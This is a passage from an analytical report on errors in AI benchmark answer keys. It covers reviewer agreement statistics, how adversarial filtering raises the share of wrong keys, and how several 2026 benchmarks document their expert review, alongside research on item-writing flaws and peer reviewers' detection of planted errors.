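Kappa here is (0.960 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.58. If the reviewers had each rejected half the items and still agreed on 96%, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.92. Kappa values are therefore hard to compare between a benchmark with few flawed drafts and one with many.

Kappa reveals a reviewer who approves everything. If reviewer A rejects 5% of items and reviewer B rejects none, they agree on 95% of items, but kappa is 0. If neither rejects anything, agreement is 100% and kappa is undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero.

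Two reviewers can have a high kappa and still miss flaws. In the three pairs from the earlier examples, every reviewer catches 60% of the flaws, yet kappa is highest for the pair that jointly misses the most.

| Pair of reviewers | Flawed items left | Share of final pool | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary strengths | 7 | 0.8% | 0.41 |
| Independent misses | 16 | 1.7% | 0.57 |
| Same blind spots | 25 | 2.7% | 0.73 |

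Reviewers with the same blind spots miss the same flaws, which raises kappa because a shared miss counts as agreement. Dropping reviewers to raise kappa could therefore make a benchmark worse. A low kappa doesn't show that reviewers are good either, since two people who flag items at random also get one. Kappa suits tasks where consistency itself is the aim, such as marking essays to a common standard.

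The table of verdicts contains more information than kappa. In 1,000 items with the percentages above, each reviewer rejects 50, and 30 of those rejections are shared. If every rejection is correct, capture-recapture suggests about 13 unseen flaws among the 930 items that both accepted, or 1.4%. Now suppose all 40 disagreements are items that reviewer A rejected and reviewer B accepted. Kappa is still 0.58, but the estimate of unseen flaws falls to zero because A found everything that B found. If a benchmark's builder publishes all four cells of the table, readers can calculate both kappa and this estimate.

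### How adversarial filters collect wrong keys

Kappa and capture-recapture describe the questions left after review, but some benchmark builders then apply an adversarial filter. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very difficult academic questions, kept only questions that models had failed. Such a filter can undo much of the reviewers' work by raising the share of questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers one of these questions correctly is marked wrong.

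Suppose 5% of keys are wrong and the models solve 80% of the sound items. Of 1,000 items, 50 have wrong keys, and all of them pass the filter if no model happens to give the wrong answer in the key. Of the 950 sound items, only the unsolved 20%, or 190, pass. The filtered benchmark has 240 items, of which 50 have wrong keys, or about 21%. If better models solve 95% of the sound items, just 47.5 of those pass on average, and wrong keys make up about 51%. In general, if *w* is the share of wrong keys and *s* the share of sound items that models solve:

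wrong keys after filtering = *w* / [*w* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *s*)]

The benchmark gets worse as models improve, even if the question writers are equally careful. If models solved 99% of candidate questions, those with wrong answer keys would make up 84% of the benchmark. Ambiguous questions and those with grader errors also tend to pass screening. *MMGist* (2026) calls such items "pseudo-hard" because models appear to fail them when the fault lies in the question or the scoring.

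The formula assumes that every wrong key passes the filter. If some model matches 20% of them, the filter removes those items and the wrong shares in the two examples fall to 17% and 46%, still several times the original 5%. Writers may also make more mistakes on difficult questions, which would raise the wrong share even without a filter.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the effect on ImageNet, whose 50,000 validation photographs other researchers had relabelled by hand. By the newer labels, 11.1% of the original ones were wrong. Among the photographs where one image-recognition program disagreed with the original label, 28% were mislabelled. Among the 1,892 where all 66 programs disagreed with it, 61% were. Requiring all 66 to disagree kept only about a fifth of the mislabelled photographs, because at least one program matched the wrong label on each of the others. But it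 kept fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled photographs, so most of those left were mislabelled. The exact percentages may not carry over to professional questions, which differ from photographs.

Even rare errors matter when the starting pool is large. *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean exam benchmark, started with 68,214 questions that annotators had checked against the original exam pages. Removing duplicates and every question that any of four models answered correctly left 3,466. If 1% of the original answer keys were wrong and all of those questions survived, they would make up about a fifth of the benchmark.

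Careful review can counteract the filter. Two independent reviewers who each catch 60% of wrong keys would reduce the 50 in the first example to 8, or 4% of the final benchmark. Reviewing after the filter gives the same result as reviewing before it, as long as the catch rate does not change, and takes much less work because the reviewers read 240 items instead of 1,000. ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that an image-recognition program had misclassified, offers some support. People selected clear photographs after the filter, and Guo's annotator later found wrong labels on 10%, about the same as in ImageNet. The filter was also less likely to select mislabeled photographs, because the program could choose among only 200 of the 1,000 labels.

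### What wrong keys do to a score

Suppose 15% of a benchmark's keys are wrong. A model answers 95% of the sound items correctly and never matches a wrong key. It scores 0.85 × 0.95, or about 81%, although its real accuracy is 95%. If a model has real accuracy *q* and matches a share *m* of the wrong keys:

score = (1 − *w*)*q* + *wm*

Setting *m* to zero is nearly right for a strong model on multiple-choice items if the wrong keys are random. With four options, a model that is wrong 5% of the time and picks evenly among the three incorrect answers matches a wrong key less than 2% of the time, while a model that is wrong 40% of the time matches one about 13% of the time. Wrong keys therefore tend to shrink the score gap between strong and weak models.

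The assumption fails when a model shares the question writer's misconception or has memorised the published answer key. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scored seven models on items in which experts had corrected the question or the answer key. The models scored 8% to 20% on the original items and 43% to 52% on the corrected ones. Some of the originals had a faulty question but a correct key, so the scores on the originals do not measure *m* exactly.

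Undeserved credit can cancel most of the credit lost to wrong keys. Guo rescored photographs from another filtered benchmark, ImageNet-Hard, with corrected labels. For the best program, 26% of the answers originally marked wrong became right, but 13% of those marked right became wrong because the old labels had named objects that were not in the picture. Its accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%. A score can therefore change little after correction even when many keys were wrong.

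Rankings change when models match wrong keys at different rates, as in the earlier example of a weaker model that overtook a perfect one. If all items carry equal weight, wrong keys alone could explain any lead smaller than their share of the benchmark. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest place to second after the revision of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems of which about 5% are invalid. This is possible because many models score close to full marks on an easy test, so a few items separate the top from the bottom.

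If the 1.7% of flawed items that two independent reviewers missed all had wrong answer keys, they would also be enough to make a close ranking unreliable. In CUFEInse's published results, the models in sixth to tenth place are within 0.94 points of each other.

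## What benchmark builders report about their own review

CUFEInse reports no figures on how its review went. Other benchmarks report more, though none gives a full record. For *SAKE*, Santilli, Daghero and Moghaddam (2026) wrote multiple-choice questions about software architecture, the overall structure of a program. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, collects olympiad-style and research problems in physics, chemistry and biology. *SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) uses questions that language models wrote from US military doctrine and defence news. *PetroBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gathers petroleum engineering questions from exams and textbooks. *InsClaimBench*, *INS-ActBench*, *BizCompass* and *Xpertbench*, discussed in earlier sections, also describe their review.

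A dash in the table marks a point on which the description of the pipeline gives no figure or rule.

| Benchmark | Who wrote the items | Who reviewed them | Answer key during review | Rule for disputes | Changed or dropped | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAKE | Its three authors | The other two authors | Visible | Discussion until all three agree | 2.7% returned, 1.7% dropped | 95.6% accepted at first review |
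| *INS-ActBench* | Exam boards; builders converted the format | Specialists in actuarial and computer science | Visible | A senior actuary decides | 9.65% revised | – |
| *InsClaimBench* | A language model, from rules that experts helped extract | Four claims experts, on about 10% of case families | Hidden | – | – | 91.5% and 91.3%; kappa 0.822 and 0.805 |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad medallists, coaches and scientists | One or two specialists, then a group | Visible | Agree or drop | – | – |
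| *BizCompass* | Mostly language models, from journals, textbooks and business documents | At least two of 70 experts | – | Two rounds of discussion, then drop | – | – |
| SALUTE | Language models | Five practitioners, on 400 items | Visible | All five must accept | None of the 400 rejected | Fleiss' kappa 0.800 to 0.983 |
| *Xpertbench* | Specialists from seven fields | A second specialist; senior spot-checks on about 30% | Visible | Return to the author until resolved | – | – |
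| PetroBench | Exams, textbooks and online documents | A specialist panel, on flagged items only | Visible | The panel revises, reviews again or removes | – | – |

Of the eight benchmarks, only SAKE, FrontierScience and Xpertbench had specialists write new questions, so the percentages measure different things. SAKE's 4% rejection rate reflects the skill of its human writers, while the 9.65% in INS-ActBench reflects how well its builders converted old exam questions.

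### What a 96% acceptance rate can mean

SAKE gives the most complete record of its review. Its three authors wrote 2,191 questions. The two who had not written a question checked its wording, answer key and fit with its category. Both reviewers accepted 2,094 unchanged. Another 60 went back to their author at least once, and the team discarded 37 as ambiguous or out of scope, which left 2,154.

Santilli and colleagues report 95.6% "first-pass agreement", but this figure is an acceptance rate. It goes down when both reviewers reject a question, even though they agree.

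The questions may have been good, the standard may have been low, or the reviewers may have hurried. The acceptance rate alone cannot separate these explanations, because it depends on how many flaws there were and on how many of them each reviewer noticed. Suppose all 97 objections were correct, every repair worked, and the two reviewers' misses were independent. The number of flaws left in the benchmark then depends on the assumed catch rate:

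| Flaws that each reviewer catches | Flawed drafts | Flaws missed by both | Share of the final 2,154 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98 | 1 | 0.05% |
| 60% | 115 | 18 | 0.9% |
| 30% | 190 | 93 | 4.3% |
| 20% | 269 | 172 | 8.0% |

Model scores narrow this range a little. GPT-5.4 chose the keyed option on 93.95% of the scored questions, so at most about 6% of the keys are wrong, unless the model makes the same mistakes as the question writers. The last row is therefore unlikely for wrong keys but still possible for ambiguous questions, where a model can guess which reading the writer intended.

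All 11 models in that test scored between 91% and 94%, a narrow range for models that differ so much in size and price. A set of questions with wrong answer keys would produce a ceiling like this. The test conditions might also explain it, since most models had to answer within ten tokens (word fragments), too few to work through a question. Two outside software architects could check whether the keys are wrong by solving the questions that every model missed.

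The builders report that 97 questions drew an objection from at least one reviewer, but not how many drew an objection from both. That count would have helped to estimate how many flawed questions both reviewers missed. Capture-recapture would put the estimate at about 6 if both had objected to 60 of the 97, but at about 190 if both had objected to only 10. The team must have had this information when it decided which questions to return.

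Each SAKE author had to review about 1,460 questions, half of them longer than 195 words. At five minutes each, that is about 120 hours, and the work took several months, so haste is a smaller problem than the reviewers' lack of independence. Every reviewer knew that one of two colleagues had written the question, and needed those same colleagues to approve about 730 of the reviewer's own questions. Santilli and colleagues acknowledge that they were the only reviewers, and they invite outsiders to check the published questions.

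### A lenient rule and a perfect result

The SALUTE audit has an even higher acceptance rate, largely because of its pass rule. Language models wrote 8,163 open-ended questions from the source texts and made multiple-choice versions of nearly all of them. GPT-5 then scored the candidates, and the builders kept 2,638 open-ended and 973 multiple-choice items. Five practitioners from a defence company audited 200 of each kind and could see the source passage and the answer as they did so.

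The practitioners gave each item a pass or a fail on four criteria:

- the item suits the defence domain
- the question and answer contain no factual errors
- the source supports the answer
- the question is clear and complete in itself

Multiple-choice items had a fifth criterion, that one option is clearly correct and the others are plausible. A practitioner accepted an item if it failed at most one criterion. All 400 items passed the audit, meaning that all five practitioners accepted each one.

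Under this rule, an item with a factual error can still pass if the practitioner finds nothing else wrong with it. Park and colleagues also publish the pass rates for each criterion, which range from 87.00% to 97.25%, and readers can use these to make a stricter count. Every practitioner accepted every item, so no practitioner failed an item on two criteria. The failures therefore don't overlap, and readers can add them up.

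The five practitioners made 2,000 item judgments, 1,000 of them on multiple-choice items. There were at least 350 failures. This minimum assumes that the 87% belongs to the criterion that applies only to multiple choice, which gives 130 failures, and that each of the other four criteria has the best rate, which gives 55 failures apiece. One item can account for at most five failures, one per practitioner, so at least 70 of the 400 items (17.5%) drew an objection from at least one practitioner.

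Some of these objections may be minor. An implausible wrong option, for example, makes a question easier without making its key wrong. But the objections were not just one person's opinion, because the practitioners agreed closely about which items failed. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two reviewers, was at least 0.800 on every criterion. A builder who wants to know how many items are flawed should count any item with a wrong key as failed, even if it is good in other respects.

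### How many minutes an item gets

INS-ActBench and BizCompass disclose something rarer than an acceptance rate, namely how much time reviewers had.

*INS-ActBench* reports revising 9.65% of its 12,050 items, or about 1,160. Building and checking the items took four months. Each knowledge or case question took about one minute to check, and each practical task in a spreadsheet or the programming language R took three. Checking therefore took about 240 hours in total, or six working weeks for one person.

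One minute is too short to solve an actuarial exam question. When five people with actuarial training later answered 300 of the items as a human baseline, they took about 20 hours each, or about four minutes per item, and still got about one in six wrong. The case questions also come with background documents that average 58,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel. The checkers can only have compared each converted item with the original exam answer.

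That choice is defensible for this benchmark, because the exam boards presumably checked their own answers. But the builders could have introduced errors when they turned written questions into multiple-choice ones and open case questions into lists from which a model must pick every correct option. The exam boards had no chance to check whether any of the new "wrong" options were defensible. The checklist covered wording, missing information and consistency with the original answer. The 9.65% combines all revisions, so a reader cannot tell how many of the 1,160 items had a wrong key and how many had an awkward sentence.

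The human baseline can serve as a small blind audit, because its five participants did not help build the benchmark and worked without the answer keys. They scored 84.4% on the knowledge questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.5% on the full set. The share of knowledge questions with wrong keys can therefore hardly exceed 6%, so most of the participants' misses were probably their own mistakes. The cause of their misses on the case questions is less certain, since they scored 79.6% and the best model scored 56.3%. Any case question to which several participants gave the same "wrong" answer is worth rechecking.

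The 70 experts who reviewed *BizCompass* had two weeks to finish. Each of the 40 academic specialists received about 400 knowledge questions, and each of the 30 practitioners received about 600 questions on business tasks. Working full time for ten days, a specialist would have about 12 minutes per question and a practitioner about 8. If they had day jobs and could spare only two hours a day, a specialist would have about 3 minutes per question and a practitioner about 2. Many of the questions need at least three linked reasoning steps, because an earlier filter removed simpler ones.

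These workloads also allow a rough estimate of how much the experts rejected. If exactly two people read each item, the specialists reviewed about 8,000 knowledge questions and the practitioners about 9,000 business tasks. The final benchmark has 6,406 knowledge questions and 8,449 business tasks. The experts therefore dropped at most about 20% of the questions and 6% of the tasks, and less if some items had more than two reviewers.

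More time might not have exposed many wrong answer keys, though, because none of the experts' scoring criteria covered whether the answer was right. The specialists scored clarity, the importance of the concept, how well the item represented the field, and the complexity of the reasoning. The practitioners scored clarity, realism, relevance to the job, and difficulty. The main protection against wrong keys came earlier, when Gemini 2.5 Pro had to copy the answer to each draft question word for word from the source document. This makes invented answers less likely, but the model could still copy the wrong passage.

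BizCompass is unusual in reporting a catch rate. Its automatic filter removed 90% of the sample questions that human experts had rejected. But the filter scores depth of reasoning, use of several sources and closeness to the source's main claim, so the 90% does not measure how many wrong answer keys it would catch.

### Testing the writers first

*Xpertbench* tried to ensure good writing by screening candidates before they wrote any items. Candidates took a proficiency exam in their own field, then wrote or annotated a trial task under the same instructions as the real work. A senior specialist reviewed the trial task, and *Xpertbench* rejected candidates whose work stayed below standard. Those selected each had at least three years of practical experience, and together they held 183 legal qualifications and 163 medical licences.

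A trial task is a better test of question writing than a CV, since a good lawyer may still write a bad exam question. The trial's benefit to this benchmark is unclear without the share of candidates who failed. It probably kept many flawed items out if 50% failed, but few if only 2% did.

A reader also can't work out how many tasks the builders rejected afterwards, because they describe a starting pool of "over 1,000" submissions and a final set of 1,346 tasks. Either the pool was considerably larger than 1,000, or some submissions became several tasks.

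Each expert could submit at most three prompts. The builders set this limit for variety, but it also restricts how many tasks one person's mistake can affect. An expert who misunderstands tax law can affect at most 3 of 1,346 tasks, whereas a SAKE question writer who misunderstands a design pattern could repeat the mistake in dozens of questions.

Xpertbench's tasks call for long written answers, so the answer key for most tasks is a list of 15 to 40 weighted yes-or-no checkpoints, such as whether a credit report calculates a particular ratio correctly. A language model drafts the list, an expert rewrites it, and a second expert from the same field checks every line. Senior experts then spot-check about 30% of the tasks. A single wrong checkpoint lowers a correct answer's score by only a fraction. But the first expert starts from the model's draft and the second from the first expert's version,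 so neither has to decide independently what a good answer contains.

### When reviewers have to find the answer themselves

Of the eight benchmarks, only InsClaimBench had a formal review in which experts worked without the answer key. Its items are model-written insurance claims, grouped into 375 families, each with a base claim and variants that change one or more facts. The builders drew about 10% of the families at random, with each type of insurance represented, and divided them between two pairs of claims experts. The two experts in each pair decided the same claims independently.

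The experts received the full claim file, the rules and the method for calculating payments. For each claim, they judged every rule true or false, made three intermediate decisions, decided whether the insurer must pay, and calculated the amount. Their answers matched the reference on 94.0% of the rules, 96.8% of the payment decisions and 96.3% of the amounts. Their pay was equivalent to 35 days of normal work for roughly 190 claims each, so they were probably under less pressure than the BizCompass reviewers.

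These are good results, and the published counts are more informative than the kappas of 0.822 and 0.805 because they can be used to estimate how often both experts rejected the reference. On average, each expert contradicted the reference on 6.0% of rules, which adds up to 12.0 points for a pair. The two experts disagreed with each other on about 8.6% of rules, and because the questions are true-or-false, exactly one of them contradicted the reference each time. The remaining 3.4 points must come from rules on which both experts contradicted it. Each of these rules is counted twice, so they make up about 1.7% of the total, and their labels are the most likely in the sample to be wrong. This estimate assumes that the contradiction and disagreement figures cover the same judgments.

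Within each pair, the disagreements also ran mostly in one direction. In one pair, the second expert said "true" where the first said "false" 332 times, and the reverse happened 126 times. In the other pair, 310 disagreements went one way and 133 the other. Random errors would have been divided roughly evenly between the two directions. One member of each pair was apparently more willing to judge that a claim met a condition, and clearer rules might have prevented some of these disagreements.

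The experts' mismatches in *InsClaimBench* are unusually concentrated. A claim involves about 23 rules on average, and the experts matched every rule in 92.5% of claims. All their mismatches therefore fall in the other 7.5%, at about 18 rules per claim if the sample resembles the whole, which is more than tossing a coin would produce. GPT-5.6 Sol matched slightly more rules than the experts did (95.5%) but got every rule right in only 36.9% of claims, as one would expect if its errors were scattered. Mixed-up files, a misunderstood instruction or a mistake in the published figure would explain the experts' result better than a real dispute about insurance.

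The experts worked from the rules they were given, so they tested whether the reference applies those rules correctly and could have missed a rule that misstates the law. They also checked only a tenth of the families, so any similar errors in the rest are still there.

Blind solving can take a lot of expert time, which may be why FrontierScience did without it. Its research problems should take a scientist three to five hours each, so two blind solutions for each of the 200 or more candidates would take at least 1,200 to 2,000 hours. Wang and colleagues instead had reviewers read the question, the answer and the full explanation. At least one independent specialist reviewed each olympiad problem, and at least two reviewed each research problem. A group of experts then reviewed everything again.

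The olympiad problems, however, have short answers and would take much less work to solve blind. Blind solving also matters more for them, because the writers had to change any question that OpenAI's own models answered correctly. This filter raises the share of wrong answer keys, and reviewers who could see the solution were in a poor position to find them.

FrontierScience's builders had over 700 questions and published 160 of them, 100 olympiad and 60 research, as an open set. They kept the others private so that they can later check whether models have memorised the published ones. The unpublished share, more than three quarters, is therefore not a rejection rate, and the number of questions that reviewers rejected cannot be worked out from the total.

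If a blind solver disagrees with the key, either may be wrong. GPQA, a 2023 set of very hard science questions, is the classic example. Wang and colleagues cite an expert baseline of 70% for it, which at the time could have meant that up to 30% of the keys were wrong. Two years later, GPT-5.2 scored 92%. If both scores refer to the same questions and the model had not memorised the answers, most of the experts' misses were their own mistakes. A builder who had deleted every question an expert got wrong would have lost many sound, difficult questions. It is better to show the solver the key afterwards and ask whether she accepts it.

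### Letting models choose what experts see

PetroBench saved expert time by using language models to pick out suspicious questions. Staff first cleaned the collected questions by hand and corrected errors they noticed. A scoring procedure then rated each question's structure, relevance to petroleum engineering and similarity to other questions. Several models answered the remaining multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. A panel of petroleum specialists checked those that a number of models consistently missed, looking for a wrong key or an ambiguity. All other questions of these types entered the benchmark without this review.

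This sends the questions most likely to have wrong keys to specialists, whereas an adversarial filter would admit them automatically. But the panel never sees a wrong key if the models make the same mistake, for example because a popular textbook contains it. Questions with written answers are even less protected, because they reach the panel only if they are too similar to another question, which has nothing to do with whether the reference answer is correct.

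PetroBench's final scores raise some doubt about its answer keys. The best model answered 65.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, and the best result on true-or-false questions, where guessing earns 50%, was 74.3%. Yet the builders rated only two multiple-choice and six true-or-false questions as advanced. They conclude that current models are weak on precise facts in petroleum engineering, which may be true, since much of the industry's knowledge is in documents that models rarely see. But wrong keys would also lower the scores, and since the best model matched only 65.3% of the multiple-choice keys, up to about a third of them could be wrong. Knowing how many flagged keys the panel corrected, confirmed and removed would help decide between the two explanations.

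### What happens when experts still disagree

Builders resolve disputes differently, and the choice affects what the benchmark measures. FrontierScience drops a question unless its writer and reviewer agree, while BizCompass allows two rounds of discussion before dropping it. Dropping disputed questions is the safest way to avoid wrong answer keys, but it also tilts the benchmark towards settled knowledge. It removes questions on which competent people differ, and these are often the ones for which a client would pay for advice.

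INS-ActBench keeps more of the difficult material by letting a senior actuary decide disputed items. The answer key for such an item is then one person's opinion, but it counts the same in the score as a key that everyone accepted. SAKE's three authors discuss their disagreements until they agree. Discussion can bring out a good argument, but it can also end because someone gives in without being persuaded.

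None of these rules deals well with a question that has two correct answers. Insurance regulation differs between countries, so an actuary in London and one in Toronto may calculate different reserves for the same policy and both be right. Accounting standards and schools of religious law differ in the same way. Xpertbench avoids part of this problem by excluding tasks whose assessment depends on subjective preference, but that exclusion doesn't cover differences between legal systems.

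A better solution is to name the authority in the question, as the regulatory specialist did when she added a date to Ms Lin's claim. INS-ActBench has some of the information needed for this, because its builders labelled items with the actuarial association that set the original exam. Scores vary a good deal by source. On case questions, GPT-5.5 scored 55.0% on North American material, 43.4% on British material and 74.0% on the rest. The builders attribute such differences to local regulation. If they are right, some answers marked wrong may be correct in another country, and a reviewer could check this by comparing the rejected answers with the relevant national rules.

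## Experiments on question writing, blinding and error detection

Experiments that change one step of a pipeline and leave the rest alone can show how training reviewers, hiding names or withholding the answer key affects the number of errors found. A benchmark builder's record cannot show this because it describes a single run of one pipeline. Most of the relevant experiments come from medical schools, whose exam questions closely resemble benchmark items, and from scientific journals, where specialists also check other specialists' work for mistakes.

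### The rules for multiple-choice questions

Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez (2002) compiled the now-standard list of 31 guidelines in *A Review of Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Guidelines for Classroom Assessment*. They compared the advice in 27 textbooks, then checked it against 27 research studies and reviews published since 1990. The table gives some of the best-known rules and how a multiple-choice version of Ms Lin's claim could break them. The stem is the part of an item before the options.

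| Rule | How Ms Lin's item could break it |
|---|---|
| Put the main idea in the stem | The stem asks only "Which statement is true?" and each option describes a different version of the claim. |
| Word the stem positively | "Which of these is NOT a reason to cancel the policy?" |
| Make every wrong option plausible, ideally a typical mistake | One option says that Ms Lin owes the insurer a car. |
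| Keep the options about equal in length | The correct option has 30 words of careful qualifications and the others have four. |
| Keep the options from overlapping | "Less than $100,000" and "less than $300,000" both appear. |
| Avoid words that give the answer away | Every wrong option contains "always" or "never". |
| Use "none of the above" with care | It is the correct option, so a model can score without knowing what the insurer owes. |

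Other rules concern content. The University of New Mexico's *Rules for Multiple-Choice Items* summarises them: each item should test one specific, important point from the test specification and avoid trivia, opinions and tricks. An earlier list by Haladyna and Downing, reproduced in the Schreyer Institute's *Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Rules*, also includes a rule to allow time for editing.

Agreement among textbooks is fairly weak evidence, because textbook writers read one another's work. The rules also barely address whether the answer key is right, so an item can follow all 31 and still have the wrong answer marked as correct. Even so, benchmark builders can use the rules as an easy check on wording, and BenchMarker applies rules of this kind to AI benchmarks.

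### What broken rules do to exam results

Medical educators call an item flawed if it breaks one of these rules, even when its answer key is correct and its meaning is clear. *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty* examined 1,925 questions by 50 teachers at a veterinary school and found only 28.8% free of such flaws. The most common flaws in the multiple-choice questions were an awkward stem (29%), implausible wrong options (23%) and a correct option that was the longest (21%). These figures measure rule violations, so they should not be compared with the rates of wrong or ambiguous items reported elsewhere in benchmark research.

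Pham, Besanko and Devitt (2018) wrote 100 pairs of questions to find out which question-writing rules matter. Both questions in a pair tested the same thing, but one broke a rule. Medical students answered them in a crossover design, which allowed a direct comparison for each kind of flaw. *Examining the impact of specific types of item-writing flaws on student performance* reports a statistically significant effect for five of the ten kinds tested.

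| Rule broken | Correct answers, sound version | Correct answers, rule-breaking version |
|---|---|---|
| Main idea in the options instead of the stem | 64.0% | 50.8% |
| Negative stem | 50.3% | 60.7% |
| Eponymous term that hints at the answer | 63.0% | 71.3% |
| Implausible wrong options | 47.0% | 51.5% |
| Correct option is the longest | 61.9% | 66.2% |

The last two effects are shaky, because a team that runs ten tests will find some small differences by chance. The first three are much stronger. One of them contradicted the team's prediction that negative stems would make questions harder. *Do item-writing flaws reduce examinations psychometric quality?* found that negative stems did make questions harder in ordinary exams, but those stems may have appeared on harder topics. The paired design is more convincing, although reversing a question can also change what a student has to know.

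Four of the five faults raised scores. A benchmark with many such faults would overstate the ability of the models that take it, and a builder who looked only for suspiciously difficult items would miss them. The effect sizes may not carry over fully to language models, because a model may be better or worse than a medical student at exploiting a clumsily written option.

Breaking item-writing rules can also change who passes an exam. Measurement Research Associates applied a 65% pass mark to real exam data and found that 71% of candidates passed on the items that followed the rules and 37% on the items that broke them. It presents this as confirmation of a 2005 study by Downing. The gap can be much smaller. Across four medical school exams, 53% of students passed on the standard items and 47% on the flawed ones, though the difference in a single exam ranged from almost nothing to 35 points.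 Flawed items can likewise change which models an insurer buys if it requires a minimum score.

### Training the writers

Subject experts do not automatically write good questions. Józefowicz, Koeppen and Case collected 555 questions from medical schools' own exams in 2002 and had them scored for quality by raters who did not know who had written them. The 92 questions by writers trained at the National Board of Medical Examiners, which produces American licensing exams, averaged 4.24 out of 5, while the 463 by other teachers averaged 2.03. In a smaller comparison with 50 questions from each group, 34% of the questions by trained medical teachers broke a question-writing rule, compared with 76% of those by untrained teachers and 88% of those by students. The untrained teachers' questions averaged no fewer faults than the students' questions.

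These gaps are large, but nobody assigned the writers to training at random, and teachers whom a licensing board invites to write questions are probably keener and more skilled to begin with. The measure is also somewhat circular, because the ratings depend at least partly on whether writers followed the rules the courses teach. *Faculty development programs improve the quality of Multiple Choice Questions items' writing* used a more independent outcome. After a workshop, questions in three medical courses separated strong students from weak ones better than the previous year's questions had. However, different students sat the two years' exams, so the workshop may not account for all of the improvement.

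*Evaluation of an Intervention to Improve Quality of Single-best Answer Multiple-choice Questions* reports that earlier research found short training courses had a similar effect to extended ones. An afternoon of training would therefore be sensible for a benchmark builder who has hired 50 claims lawyers, and it should reduce clumsy options and muddled stems. It may not reduce wrong answer keys, which none of these studies counted.

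Review panels can catch some of what training misses. *Development of a shared item repository for progress testing in veterinary education* reports that reviewers rejected 52% of the exam questions submitted to a bank shared by several veterinary schools before any student saw them. Only one school had much experience with progress testing and strict review, which may explain the high rate. More teachers later attended writing workshops and began to use new question formats, but the share of items rejected for falling outside the syllabus stayed about the same. Writers seem to need separate instruction, not just practice, to keep items within the syllabus.

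The 52% doesn't prove that the panel chose well. To test that, the schools would have to give students both accepted and rejected questions and hide the reviewers' verdicts from whoever analysed the results.

### How many planted errors reviewers find

Journal editors can test reviewers more directly by inserting known errors into a paper, sending it out and counting how many the reports mention. *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026), a review of 52 published experiments on peer review, describes a famous case at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Baxt and colleagues invented a trial of a migraine drug with 10 major and 13 minor errors. One error was that the fictional researchers chose each day's treatment by flipping a coin at midnight. The 203 reviewers who returned a report missed 68% of the major errors and 75% of the minor ones.

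Two experiments at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, gave similar results. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper the journal had already accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three papers and randomly assigned 607 reviewers to one of two kinds of training or to none.

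| Experiment | Sample | Planted errors | Average share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 203 reports | 10 major | 32% |
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 reports | 8 | About 25% |
| Schroter and colleagues | 607 reviewers | 9 major in each paper | 29%, 30% and 33% |

The earlier calculations on blind review assumed that each reviewer catches 60% of flawed items. If each caught 30%, two independent reviewers would miss 49 of 100 flawed items instead of 16. In a finished benchmark that also contains 900 sound items, flawed items would then make up 5.2% of the total instead of 1.7%.

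Benchmark reviewers probably catch more than 30% of errors. A journal paper has many things to check, whereas an item may have 100 words and one answer. Journal reviewers also have little reason to list every error once they have found enough to reject the paper. Only 15 of Baxt's 203 reviewers recommended acceptance, and 84% of Godlee's found at least one weakness. But the typical bad item has a single flaw, so a reviewer who misses it has no other reason to reject the item. The 30% figure is a poor estimate of the catch rate for benchmark items, but it is a reason not to assume that the rate is high.

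The experiments also suggest that some errors are much easier to see than others. In all three of Schroter and colleagues' papers, reviewers most often noticed that the trial assigned patients to treatments in a biased way. More than 60% of those who rejected a paper mentioned this error, about twice the average rate for major errors. Reviewers were especially poor at noticing errors about a study's context. The equivalent in insurance might be a claim that is internally consistent but ignores a regulation the question never mentions.

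Training reviewers has had disappointing results. Both of Schroter's training groups found more major errors than the control group soon after training, but ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes open peer review, notes that the benefit was no longer apparent six months later. Cochrane, a network that evaluates medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection. *Annals of Emergency Medicine* tried mentoring, pairing new reviewers with some of its best ones for their first three reviews. Editors later rated the mentored reviewers' work at 3.5 out of 5, against 3.4 for reviewers without a mentor, though the trial had fewer than 50 reviewers and could have missed a modest benefit.

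Choosing reviewers carefully looks more promising. Callaham and colleagues compared editors' ratings of reviewers with the number of flaws those reviewers reported in a fictitious manuscript. Highly rated reviewers reported twice as many as poorly rated ones. A reviewer's tendency to recommend rejection was a poor guide to their ability to detect flaws, so a benchmark builder can't assume that harsher reviewers will catch more errors.

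Benchmark builders don't have editors with years of ratings, but they can also plant errors. Suppose the coordinator changes the keys of 100 items that several experts have already confirmed, and mixes them into the review pool. If reviewers object to 60 of them, their catch rate for wrong keys is about 60%, give or take 10 points. The Rogan–Gladen correction requires this rate, which is missing from the records of all eight builders in the previous section. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, such as a time limit counted from the wrong date, because a random wrong option would be too easy to spot and would inflate the catch rate. The coordinator also has to restore the correct keys before publication.

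### What hiding names changes

*The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review* (1990) reports the first major trial of hiding authors' names from reviewers. McNutt and colleagues sent each of 127 manuscripts to two reviewers and removed the authors' names from one copy, chosen at random. Editors, who did not know which reviews were blinded, rated the blinded ones higher, at 3.5 out of 5 compared with 3.1 for the others.

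Two trials published in 1998 did not repeat this success. Justice and colleagues (1998) ran a similar trial at several biomedical journals and found no difference in review quality. About a third of the blinded reviewers identified the authors anyway, but excluding those cases did not change the result. Van Rooyen and colleagues (1998) found a difference too small to matter to an editor. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled three trials with 1,024 manuscripts and estimated a gain of 0.12 standard deviations. The confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 0.36, so a small benefit is still possible.

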